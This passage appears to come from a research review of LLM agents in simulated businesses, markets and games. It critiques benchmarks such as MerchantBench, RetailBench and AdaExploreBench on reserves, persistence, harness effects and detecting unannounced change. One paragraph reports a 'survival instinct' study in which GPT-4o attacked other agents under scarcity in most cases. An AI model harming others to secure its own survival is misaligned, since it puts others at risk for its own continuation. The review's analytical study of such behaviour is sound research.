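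The study also concludes that larger models do not reliably do better than smaller ones, and the first version notes that Qwen3.5-9B beat Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than 40 times its size. The general conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the Qwen comparison is much weaker. The smaller model survived four times out of five and the larger one once out of five, which is not enough to establish a difference. If both had the same true survival rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 21% of the time.

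There is better evidence that Qwen3.5-9B differs from the group as a whole. If the eight survivals had fallen at random among the 50 runs, some model would have had four or more only about 1.4% of the time. So Qwen3.5-9B probably had an advantage in this environment. This doesn't show that small models in general have one, since Llama 3 8B survived only once.

### Foresight or ordinary caution

Two professionals with more than 8 and more than 14 years of experience in company finance played the same simulation and built up an average of more than $150 million in cash within the first 20 months. The researchers say that the professionals anticipated the downturn. They may just have been cautious, and the rules of the simulation made caution very profitable.

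After 20 months, the downturn was still at least 20 months away. It is hard to foresee a downturn that far ahead from monthly figures on growth, interest rates and share prices. The professionals may have recognised the period, since they had worked through much of it and the data were real, though anonymised. But they could also have raised the money because a lending company needs cash and funding was available. Most finance directors would expect at least one bad period in eleven years without knowing when it would come.

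The scoring formula gave them another reason to raise cash, because it counts cash in full, even if the cash comes from selling new shares and is left in the bank. The professionals' average score was $152.2 million, of which $136.7 million was cash. Revenue accounted for only about $16 million, so the company was earning about $3 million a year at the end. A player who followed the formula would therefore raise as much cash as possible in any economy, with or without a forecast.

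The two people also used quite different methods. Because there were only two, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to work out each person's figures. One raised about $110 million, all from new shares, and the other about $304 million, half of it in loans. Each sold more in new shares than the company's starting value of $105 million. Real investors would be unlikely to allow this on such easy terms, so the gap between people and models partly reflects who discovered this generous rule.

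Qwen3.5-9B was the only other model to build a comparable reserve, and its cash peaked at about $100 million on average. In the run the researchers describe, it first requested funding by month 3 in response to a shrinking loan book. The reserve helped it through the downturn, but its stated reason for raising the money was growth.

A fair test of foresight would compare three versions of the environment: one with warning signs before a downturn, one with the same signs but no downturn, and one with a downturn but no signs. Agents that build a larger reserve only when the signs are informative have some ability to anticipate, whereas those that build the same reserve in every version are just cautious.

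### Trading in rising and falling markets

The cost of caution is clearer in trading, where an agent that holds cash misses part of any rise in prices. A test that covers both rising and falling markets can therefore distinguish good timing from a general preference for cash. However, *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a review of trading agents, finds that most evaluations last six to twelve months and stay within a single market regime.

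Studies that compare market phases reach different conclusions. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) sorts years into bull years (a rise of at least 20%), bear years (a fall of at least 20%) and sideways years. It finds language model strategies too cautious in bull years and too aggressive in bear years. In *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), however, all the agents earned more than a buy-and-hold portfolio in the upturn of May to August 2025, but less in the downturn of January to April.

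The model rankings in StockBench also changed between the two periods. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the downturn to first in the upturn, while Kimi K2 stayed about level. Chen and colleagues suggest that some models suit particular market conditions. But GPT-OSS-120B's rise may be partly luck, because its returns varied the most of any model's, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points between runs. In the main four-month test, each model had three runs, and the best and worst models were only 5.3 points apart.

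The most detailed evidence comes from Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, who tested six models in 91 runs over three periods. The agents could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks and made decisions every fifth trading day. In some runs, Wang hid the names and dates so that the models were less likely to recognise the period. The average returns in those runs were:

| Strategy | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
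|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

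Every model did better than the index fund in 2022 and worse in 2026. Wang found that the agents held 44% of their money in stocks on an average day in 2022 and 57% in 2026. Much of their advantage in 2022 came from holding less of a falling market, so that year's results alone are weak evidence of good judgement in a crisis. The same habit cost them money in 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an extreme case, with returns that hardly moved with the market in 2022 and a small gain that was about what cash would have earned.

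When the market peaked on 19 February 2020, just before an abrupt crash, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. At the low on 23 March, they held 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. They built their reserve during the fall, too late to prevent much of the loss, and kept much of it during the recovery. In an exaggerated version of this pattern, an investor who keeps 69% in stocks throughout a fall of 33.7% and 14% throughout a full recovery ends up 18% poorer, even though the market has returned to its starting level.

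At each decision, the agents' prompt labelled the market as risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off and gave the readings behind the label, so detecting a change in the market probably wasn't their main difficulty. The agents reacted to worse conditions, but they had no good rule for how much cash to hold beforehand or when to reinvest it.

Agents could follow a rule to hold reserves when they were given one. Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets, and GPT-5.6 Luna's share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The portfolio's largest drop from a peak also shrank by 9.4 points. A minimum cash balance would be easy to try in EnterpriseArena, where it might help an agent like GPT-5.4 more than a better forecast would.

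The disagreement between the three studies may therefore come from how much cash each set of agents held, as well as from the different models and periods. StockBench agents start with only cash, whereas the buy-and-hold portfolio is fully invested from the first day. That could explain why every StockBench model had a smaller maximum loss than the portfolio from March to June 2025. It doesn't explain why the agents earned less in the downturn, when cash should have helped them. They may have bought too early or picked worse stocks, but the returns alone aren't enough to tell which.

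Volatility, meaning how sharply prices move, may be a better way to divide markets than direction. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) found that agents' results varied with volatility, but that trading with or against the recent trend made no measurable difference. An agent with rules designed for large price movements may do badly in a quiet market even if prices rise.

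### Spreading hazards and limited energy

In the grid world of *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, an agent must collect three keys and leave through a door before its steps run out. It sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Hazards can spread to neighbouring squares at every step. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" condition can change how reliable the agent's actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the environment may move the agent to another square. At step 100, the agent's abilities change, so that its moves fail more often or looking around uses more energy.

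Energy is the reserve. The agent uses it to see further, uncover hidden squares and interact with objects, and its actions fail more often when energy is low. Energy also matters for finding keys. The map normally starts with only two of the three keys, so at least one has to come from a hidden square or from one of two special squares with undisclosed rules. A special square produces a key half the time if the agent's energy is high. If the agent's energy is low and a hazard is next to the square, the square becomes a hazard. Even an agent that always kept its energy high would get the third key in only 75% of games if it relied on the two special squares alone.

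The researchers tested five models on 50 games for each grid size. The table gives the share of games each model won, with the average length of its winning games in brackets.

| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35 steps) | 40% (51 steps) | 26% (85 steps) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23 steps) | 22% (32 steps) | 30% (42 steps) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43 steps) | 28% (37 steps) | 38% (73 steps) |
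| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31 steps) | 42% (55 steps) | 32% (53 steps) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110 steps) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-235B won one game in 150. It spent most of its energy early on interactions and rarely looked around first, so it had little left when conditions got worse. GPT-5 mini used more of its early steps to look around than the other leading models did, and its wins took the fewest steps at every grid size. The researchers connect this early looking around with its efficiency, although GPT-5 mini didn't have the highest success rate.

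These results are hard to treat as evidence of adaptation because the winning games were so short. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, and the weather first changes at step 25, so many of those wins must have ended before anything but the spreading hazards had changed. Wins lasted past step 50 on average only for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the largest grid and, by a few steps, for two models on the 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 grids.

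Qwen3-235B's single win, at 110 steps, is the only exception. Finishing early is a sensible response to an environment that will get worse, but it doesn't show that an agent can cope after conditions worsen.

The game also gives the agent a log of recent events, which can include an entry for a shift in the environment, so some changes are at least partly announced.

To isolate the effect of each disturbance, the researchers switched off all the others and varied its strength. Faster-spreading hazards generally reduced success. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes collapsed under stronger disturbances, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed fairly stable. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because the moves helped it explore. Each result comes from only five games, so one game changes a success rate by 20 percentage points, and the apparent differences between models could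 easily disappear in a larger test.

The researchers also tried to predict wins and losses from nine features of each game, including how fast hazards spread, and were right about 60% of the time. Always predicting a loss would have done about as well in the main test, where the four stronger models lost 63.5% of their games. The analysis therefore adds little evidence about which disturbances cause failure.

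Agents can also exhaust their reserves without any abrupt change. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports a simulation in which many groups searched for energy together until it ran out and all their members died. The agents' behaviour under scarcity depended heavily on how the task was worded. GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83.3% of cases under the original prompt, but in only 16.7% after the researchers added a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game.

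## Agents that stop checking or stop acting

A reserve gives an agent time to respond to a shift, but the agent still has to notice the shift. In most of these simulations, it must call a tool to see sales by product, supplier prices or market news, and it can let time pass without doing so. To cope with a shift, an agent must therefore keep collecting current information and making decisions.

Stable conditions give an agent little reason to keep checking. In the shop with two policies, an agent that reviews its figures every morning and one that never looks both have 6,000 after 60 days. Since the reviews don't seem to improve earnings, the agent may cut them down to one or two figures and later stop looking, and this won't hurt its takings until day 61.

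GPT-5.4 hardly acted in EnterpriseArena, so its activity could not fall much. A simulated online shop gives better evidence of decline because many agents there were active at first.

### A year in MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small shop to run for 365 simulated days. The benchmark's 98,843 products and their daily demand come from 1688, Alibaba's Chinese wholesale site. The shop holds no stock, so when a customer orders, the simulator buys the item with the shop's cash. The money from a normal sale arrives up to a week after delivery. The agent starts with ¥2,000 in cash and a ¥1,000 deposit, and it can list up to 50 products at once.

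The agent gets a decision window every 12 hours, for a total of 730. Each window opens with a short summary of the shop's finances, orders and supplier changes. The agent can then use 26 tools to research products, set prices and replace listings. Tool calls cost the shop nothing.

In MerchantBench, demand follows the seasons, with different cycles for products such as electric fans and hot water bags. Suppliers sometimes change prices, withdraw products or ship late, and these problems last one to four weeks. A listing's traffic also changes with age. It peaks 14 days after the agent puts the listing up, according to the published formula, then falls to half its peak after about 102 days and to 14% by the end of the year. The agents are told about the rise but not the decline. MerchantBench therefore tests gradual drift and short disturbances more than abrupt regime shifts, but an agent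 will still do badly if it sets up a good shop in June and then leaves it alone.

Shi and colleagues ran eight models three times in each of two harnesses, for 48 runs. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal loop of reasoning and tool calls. The other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning, long-term memory and saved procedures. To measure persistence, the researchers calculated, for each 30-day stretch of a run, the share of decision windows with at least one tool call. They reported the lowest share, which the table calls "lowest activity".

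| Player | Net assets, ReAct | Lowest activity, ReAct | Net assets, Hermes | Lowest activity, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥40,890 | 99.4% | ¥52,930 | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥31,890 | 45.0% | ¥35,560 | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | ¥25,730 | 53.3% | ¥42,320 | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥24,990 | 10.6% | ¥23,960 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | ¥20,740 | 52.2% | ¥29,420 | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ¥20,660 | 11.1% | ¥59,460 | 22.2% |
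| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥14,470 | 40.6% | ¥24,690 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ¥6,560 | 30.6% | ¥16,710 | 33.3% |

Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged ¥217,610, and their lowest activity was 100%. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached 27.3% of that average. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain because its three runs had a standard deviation of about ¥33,000. All eight models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

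### Four ways the shops declined

The summary on the *MerchantBench* project page lists four failures: agents gradually stop acting, narrow their focus, fail to respond to delayed feedback, and use memory to reinforce wrong assumptions.

The evidence that agents stop acting is the strongest because it covers every run. In 10 of the 16 combinations, agents made no tool call in more than half the windows of their least active month. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct was active in 68% of windows in the first quarter and 23% in the last. In one Kimi K2.6 run in Hermes, the agent gave a reason for stopping. It concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful actions available, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows.

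Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct also narrowed its attention. As its activity fell, supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of its tool calls, though their number may not have risen, since the agent was dropping nearly everything else. Supplier problems already appear in the summary at the start of each window, but the agent must call a tool to get the daily market report, which covers changes in what customers search for. An agent with this routine still reacts to a supplier's price rise but can miss a change of season. The people chose better products as the seasons changed. Their average listing had higher demand than 56% of the catalogue in June and more than 80% in December and January.

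The evidence on delayed feedback comes from selected runs, with no count of how often each response occurred. A bad product looks good at first because sales come in before refunds and poor reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad outcomes to the listing responsible and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product for further observation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the affected listings unchanged after refunds. The human participants removed a popular but risky product and also searched for a similar one to keep the demand.

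Memory errors also come from individual runs. In one Hermes run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak listings would send more traffic to the rest. It cut its active listings from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322. In the simulator, demand for one listing doesn't depend on how many others there are, so each removal only lost sales.

The agent could easily have read its own figures as confirming the mistake. Suppose 25 listings each sell four items a week and another 25 each sell one. Removing the weaker half raises average sales per listing from 2.5 to 4, but total sales fall from 125 to 100. The remaining listings then age and weaken, so the agent finds more to remove. Careful notes didn't prevent this. Claude Opus 4.8 made 261 memory calls over its three Hermes runs and labelled its hypotheses as validated or rejected, but the reliability of those labels depended on how well it had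 tested the hypotheses.

A wrong belief about the simulation's end date was easier to correct than Claude Opus 4.8's belief about traffic, which no particular date would disprove. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots. It found the mistake when the simulation continued past day 285.

### Activity is not enough

A fixed program in MerchantBench checked the shop every day and replaced products that had supplier problems or had sold nothing for a week. It was active in every window but finished with only ¥24,480, less than 10 of the 16 model combinations did. Across those 16 combinations, the correlation between activity in the least active month and final net assets is only about 0.31. The richest combination was inactive in more than three quarters of the windows in its least active month.

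Inactivity probably explains only part of the gap between agents and people. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, which stayed active in nearly every window and made 7,257 tool calls, not far below the people's 8,311, yet ended with less than a fifth of their net assets. The people handled 9,442 orders on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol handled 996. Both kept their shelves nearly full, so the difference must come largely from which products they listed and at what prices.

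### The supermarket in RetailBench

Two 2026 papers share the name *RetailBench* and much of their simulator, but their results aren't directly comparable. The March paper (*RetailBench*, 2026) has three difficulty levels and introduces a method called Evolving Strategy and Execution. The June paper (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models at a single difficulty level and does not include the method.

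In the June version, an agent runs a supermarket for up to 180 days, with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. It sets prices, orders stock and chooses 40 products for the shelves. It starts with a budget of 30,000 and pays rent of 600 a day. Sales records from the American grocery chain Dominick's determine the number of customers and how they respond to prices. Twenty news items appear each day, and on average only two affect demand or suppliers' prices. The agent can read the text but can't see how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

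Zhang and colleagues report one run per model, the one that survived longest across the available harnesses, so typical results were probably worse.

| Player | Days survived | Final net worth | Units sold | Share of units returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 8.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 86,214 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 23,521 | 10.8% |
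| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 35,622 | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 7,016 | 13.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 11,305 | 10.3% |
| Program with hidden information | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 2.0% |

An agent that never ordered anything could pay the shop's rent for 50 days. The comparison program ends its run after ten consecutive days of negative funds. If the same rule applied to the agents, one that did nothing would last about 60 days. GLM-5.1 and Grok-4.3 traded but lasted no longer than that, even though GLM-5.1 made about 40 tool calls a day.

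Zhang and colleagues identify three failures, the first of which is acting on incomplete evidence. They expect an agent to check stock, recent sales, supplier prices and some indication of supplier quality before placing an order, and the current price, cost, stock and sales history before changing a price. GPT-5.5 had all the required evidence for 97% of its actions, and Grok-4.3 had it for none. The measure counts only checks made on the same day, so an agent that sensibly relies on yesterday's supplier ratings gets no credit for them. This could lower some scores unfairly, but it seems unlikely to explain a score of zero.

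Agents also relied too much on surface-level information. They could easily see a supplier's price but could learn its quality only through returns and customer reviews, and they often chose cheap suppliers whose goods were returned. The return rates in the table fit this explanation. However, the comparison program reads each supplier's quality directly, so part of its advantage comes from information that agents could not get however much they checked.

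The agents also lacked a consistent policy. They lost track of important products and often didn't return to a product after the delayed effects of a decision appeared. The March version of *RetailBench* reports that general strategies stayed fairly steady, but the products and suppliers in the daily plans changed more erratically. Its measure is hard to interpret because it tracks how much the similarity between consecutive days fluctuates. An agent that replaced its entire plan every day would have a constant similarity of zero and count as perfectly stable.

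The March paper also comes close to a paired test of outside events. Its Middle and Hard levels have the same budget, rent and product categories, but only Hard has news. The seven models survived 46.5 days on average without news and 45.5 with it. Individual results moved in both directions, with Grok-4.1 Fast lasting 17 days less with news and Qwen-235B lasting 11 days more. Most runs were failing with or without news, since the opening budget would have covered 50 days of rent with no sales. RetailBench therefore provides good evidence that agents run shops poorly, but little evidence of how they respond to changed conditions.

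### Evolving Strategy and Execution

If agents tend to shorten their reviews, the harness can require a review. Evolving Strategy and Execution does this by separating a daily strategy decision from the many individual actions that follow.

Each simulated day begins with a strategy phase. The harness shows the agent its current strategy, and the agent uses tools to examine stock, sales over the past 30 to 60 days, customer ratings, supplier prices and cash. It can't place orders or change prices yet. It compares the situation with previous days and decides whether to revise the strategy.

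The agent writes the strategy in three layers. The top layer contains general guidelines, such as "prioritise high-margin products", which can stay in place for many days. The middle layer lists the products that need attention, their suppliers, planned price changes, and products or news to monitor. The bottom layer lists the day's proposed orders and price changes.

In the execution phase that follows, the agent can no longer edit the strategy, but it can still check new data and skip, change or add actions. When it ends the day, the harness starts another strategy phase. The agent can act many times a day but change the strategy at most once. If it sees a surprising figure at midday, it can alter an order, but it can't revise the strategy until the next strategy phase.

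The researchers compared the method with three alternatives at the Easy level. The main baseline was a daily version of Reflection, in which the agent writes an analysis of its performance after each day. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 Fast, with both approaches. Average survival rose from 51.0 days with Reflection to 56.0 with the method, average daily income rose from 185 to 228, and the share of stock that expired fell from 10.6% to 6.1%. A fixed program survived all 180 days and earned 729 a day.

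The gain in survival is uncertain. Five models survived longer with the new method and three survived for less time. If the method had no effect, differences this uneven would still produce an average change of at least five days, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The evidence for a gain in income is somewhat stronger, since six of the eight models earned more.

Only GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.2 ran in all four harnesses. They survived an average of 62.6 days with the new method, 59.1 with daily Reflection, 53.7 with a planning harness called Plan-and-Act, and 53.1 with Reflection after every step. The new method's lead depends on GPT-5.2, which seems to have had a single run in each harness. The other two models survived longer with daily Reflection, averaging 56.7 days compared with 53.3 with the new method.

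The Easy level has no news, so this comparison doesn't measure whether the method helps after an outside shock. A compulsory review can also leave out most products. In the strategy phase, models considered about 5 to 9 of the 25 products at the Easy level and about 5 to 13 of the 96 at the Hard level.

### Lost attention, saved effort or the harness

Checking less often can be sensible when each check has a cost. Suppose a check costs *c*, a shift has a chance *λ* of occurring on any day, and each day of delay costs *L*. An agent that checks every *T* days notices a shift about *T*/2 days late on average. Its expected daily cost is roughly

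*c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*)). In the shop with two policies, *L* is 80. If a check costs 10 and the daily chance of a shift is 1%, the best interval is five days. If checks are free, the agent should look every day.

A long quiet period can also justify fewer checks, because it suggests that shifts are rare. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) describes checking less often after unchanged observations as one natural way to save effort. By the formula above, however, an agent that concludes shifts are a quarter as frequent as it thought should only double its interval, and it should never stop checking.

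In MerchantBench, checks take no money from the shop, so saving effort can't directly raise the score. They do fill the model's context, which may be a hidden drawback. The standard Hermes instructions also include a direction to be "targeted and efficient" in investigations, but this can't explain the whole decline, because ReAct lacks it and Qwen3.7-Max's activity fell more steeply with ReAct. An agent that made no tool call in a window had still received the summary and may have decided that nothing needed doing, so the missing call doesn't prove that it lost attention.

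The harness clearly affects results in MerchantBench, but probably not mainly by making agents more persistent. Across the eight models, average net assets were 53% higher in Hermes than in ReAct, while average lowest activity was slightly lower (39% in Hermes and 43% in ReAct). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.7-Plus were less persistent in Hermes but still ended with higher net assets. Hermes changes the memory, tools and instructions together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

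A more direct test would copy a run on day 200 and give one copy a fresh context with the same notes. If that copy went back to full reviews, the accumulated context would be the likely cause of the decline. If it stayed passive, the cause would more likely be the notes, the state of the shop or the model's general tendencies. Another version could put the daily market report into every summary. If the agent then adjusted its products, that would show it had been able to respond but hadn't been collecting the information.

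E-Commerce Bench is better suited to studying whether agents cut back on checks rationally, because checks there use up working time. But an agent that skips to the next day forfeits its remaining minutes, so a check takes time from other work only on days the agent would otherwise fill. Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2,628, though one turn can include a dozen tool calls. The minutes left unused each day would show whether a model that checked little was short of time.

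The clearest evidence of a harness effect comes from much shorter tasks. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to watch simulated websites and respond to events, such as a new job advertisement that mentions a particular skill. One harness let the agent sleep for a chosen time before looking again. The other let it wait until the page met a specified condition. GPT-5.4 completed 56% of 40-minute tasks with the sleep tool and 69% with the waiting tool, at about a tenth of the cost ($0.48 against $4.65).

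The model and the tasks were the same, so the waiting tool probably accounts for most of the difference. The tool may be harder to use in a long business simulation. The instructions in SentinelBench tell the agent what to watch for, but an agent facing an unannounced shift may not know which condition to specify.

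## Detecting a change that is not announced

An agent that keeps checking its figures still has to decide whether a bad one reflects chance or a real change. Suppose a shop's daily takings average 100, with a standard deviation of about 20. The average then falls to 80, and nobody tells the agent. Under the old regime, the shop took 80 or less on about one day in six, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. A month averaging 80 would be convincing, but by then the shop would have taken 600 less than it would have at the old average.

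### The cumulative sum rule

One classical way to decide is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) traces to a 1954 paper by Page. The agent keeps a running total of shortfalls, *S*, and updates it every day:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + expected value − observed value − *k*)

The detector raises an alarm when *S* goes above a threshold, *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each day stops ordinary variation from building up in *S*. Because *S* can't go below zero, a very good month doesn't hide a later fall.

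With *k* = 10 and *h* = 50, one bad day of 60 under the old regime raises *S* from 0 to 30. If the next three days bring in 105, 102 and 98, *S* drops to 15, then 3, then 0. After average takings fall to 80, *S* grows by about 100 − 80 − 10 = 10 a day. It reaches 50 after five days and passes it on the sixth. With random variation, the average delay is about 5.4 days.

The allowance is usually half the drop the agent wants to detect. If takings fell only to 95, *S* would tend to shrink by 5 a day, and only bad luck would set off the alarm. In the earlier shop with two policies, takings fell from 100 to −20, so *S* would jump to 110 on the first day.

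The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. The table assumes that daily takings are independent and normally distributed. The last column also assumes that the fall comes after 100 days, each false alarm costs 100 and each day of delay costs 20.

| Threshold *h* | Average days until a false alarm | Average delay after the fall | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 3.5 days | 540 |
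| 50 | 69 | 5.4 days | 250 |
| 80 | 340 | 8.3 days | 200 |
| 100 | 940 | 10.3 days | 220 |

Lowering *h* from 100 to 50 halves the delay but makes false alarms about 14 times as frequent. At 50, a shop in a stable world would have about five false alarms a year. The best threshold depends on how often shifts occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and an agent in a new environment usually doesn't know either of these.

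Clearer signals shorten the delay in detecting a change. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a program updates the probability that a tool has become unreliable. A warning sign appears 2% of the time while the tool works. If the sign appears 30% of the time after the tool degrades, the program needs about five observations on average to reach a 90% probability that the tool has degraded. If the sign appears 99% of the time, one observation is enough. This setup makes detection look easier than it is, because the program starts with a 50% probability that the tool has already degraded, and the test doesn't count false alarms.

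Statistical detectors also miss many changes. *Scale or speed?* (2026) applied several to financial returns whose volatility changes abruptly. At a target of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, CUSUM caught 22.8% of the changes within 100 observations. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 9.5%. An agent that misses a change may therefore have done as well as the data allowed, so a test needs a reference for comparison to rule this out.

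A test also needs stretches in which nothing changes. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how many real shifts a system detects, how quickly it responds and how often it reports shifts that didn't happen. Without the last measure, a system that constantly reports shifts would score very well.

Language models can detect a large change in a stream of numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model read 1,000 numbers averaging 300, followed by numbers averaging 700. The average of its predictions moved quickly to the new level, while their spread took longer to settle. This was an easy case because the jump was large and the model did not have to request the data.

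### Hidden rules in AdaExploreBench

*AdaExploreBench*, published in October 2026, tests agents on rules they have to discover. In one episode, the agent is a production supervisor who chooses one of four actions for each work order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. Each order comes with eight numbers, such as the remaining labour hours and the trend in the line's output. Only three affect which action is best, and the agent doesn't know which three.

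The hidden rule turns these three factors into a score between −1 and 1. A higher score calls for a stronger action, and the best action changes at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The rules come from four families:

- An additive rule adds up the factors with weights, so one high value can make up for a low one.
- A conjunctive rule depends on the weakest factor, so every condition has to hold.
- A disjunctive rule depends on the strongest factor, so one condition is enough.
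- A lexicographic rule checks the factors in a fixed order and uses the first decisive one.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 cases and see, for free, what all four actions would earn on each. After batch five, six or seven, the rule changes. A new factor replaces one of the rule's three, and the effect of another reverses, so that a higher value now calls for a weaker action instead of a stronger one, or the other way round. The researchers chose the later cases so that an agent that had learned the old rule perfectly and kept using it would be wrong on half of them.

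The agent's instructions say that the rule may change and that a much worse batch could be a sign of this, but they never say whether or when a change has occurred. The agent knows what kind of event to look for, which makes the task easier than most of the business simulations.

The 256 test episodes cover finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions and is scaled so that random choices average 0% and perfect ones score 100%. Seven of the eight models also ran three control versions. The first removes the rule change. The second keeps past cases and choices in the agent's context, whereas the standard version keeps only the payoffs. The third forces the agent to probe before every batch.

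| Model | Standard version | No rule change | Past cases kept | Forced probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
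| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

The two weakest models stayed close to random guessing throughout. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change and then recovered only partly. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change.

### What the control versions show

Removing the change raised the scores of six models by an average of 6.2 points, or 5.3 with Qwen3.5-9B included. The change comes about halfway through an episode and can affect only the cases after it, so an overall gain of 6.2 points means roughly 12 points on those later cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points overall, or nearly 30 on the later cases. The weakest models gained almost nothing, probably because they hadn't learned the first rule before it changed.

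Removing the change raised GPT-6 Sol's score by only 0.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with its drop after the change. If it ended at least 6.9 points below its earlier level, the gain should have been several points. The researchers say its standard score was already close to the most it could reach without a change, but this doesn't explain why that limit was so low. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy may also have slipped in the second half of the unchanged episodes, perhaps because it falsely detected a change. The benchmark has no false alarm rate, so there is no way to check.

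Keeping past cases in context helped more, by an average of 9.4 points for the same six models and 10.3 for all seven. The researchers conclude that agents reason well from good evidence but are poor at collecting it. That seems right as an account of how agents learn a rule, but less convincing for how they detect a change.

The researchers also asked each agent, just before the change and at the end, which factors mattered and in which direction. They then scored how much of the change the two answers captured. Across the seven models, this score averaged 22.6% in the standard version and 20.7% with past cases kept. The extra evidence improved the agents' decisions but did not help them identify what had changed. Qwen3.8-27B, however, made worse decisions with past cases kept, possibly because it relied on cases from the old regime. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 per episode and almost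 never repeated an old probe.

Forcing agents to probe more didn't improve their decisions. The average number of different probes rose from 43 to 63, but calibrated accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points across the six models, which could easily be chance. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. The average score for identifying the change rose from 22.6% to 26.1%, mostly because of Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suspect that agents choose uninformative probes, but this is a guess based on ruling out other explanations, since they didn't measure probe quality.

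In 36.3% of the episodes where the agent described the rule both before and after the change, the two descriptions were identical. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 12.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. An agent that gave identical descriptions may still have noticed its payoffs fall without finding out why. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports that agents working in a computer terminal often encountered evidence of a change but didn't diagnose its cause or revise their strategy.

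### Repeating an old probe

An agent in *AdaExploreBench* could detect the change much more easily by saving a few probes and repeating them before every batch than by watching for a bad batch. The rules contain no randomness, so the same case always has the same payoffs until the rule changes. A single different payoff would prove that the rule had changed, so the agent would not need a threshold.

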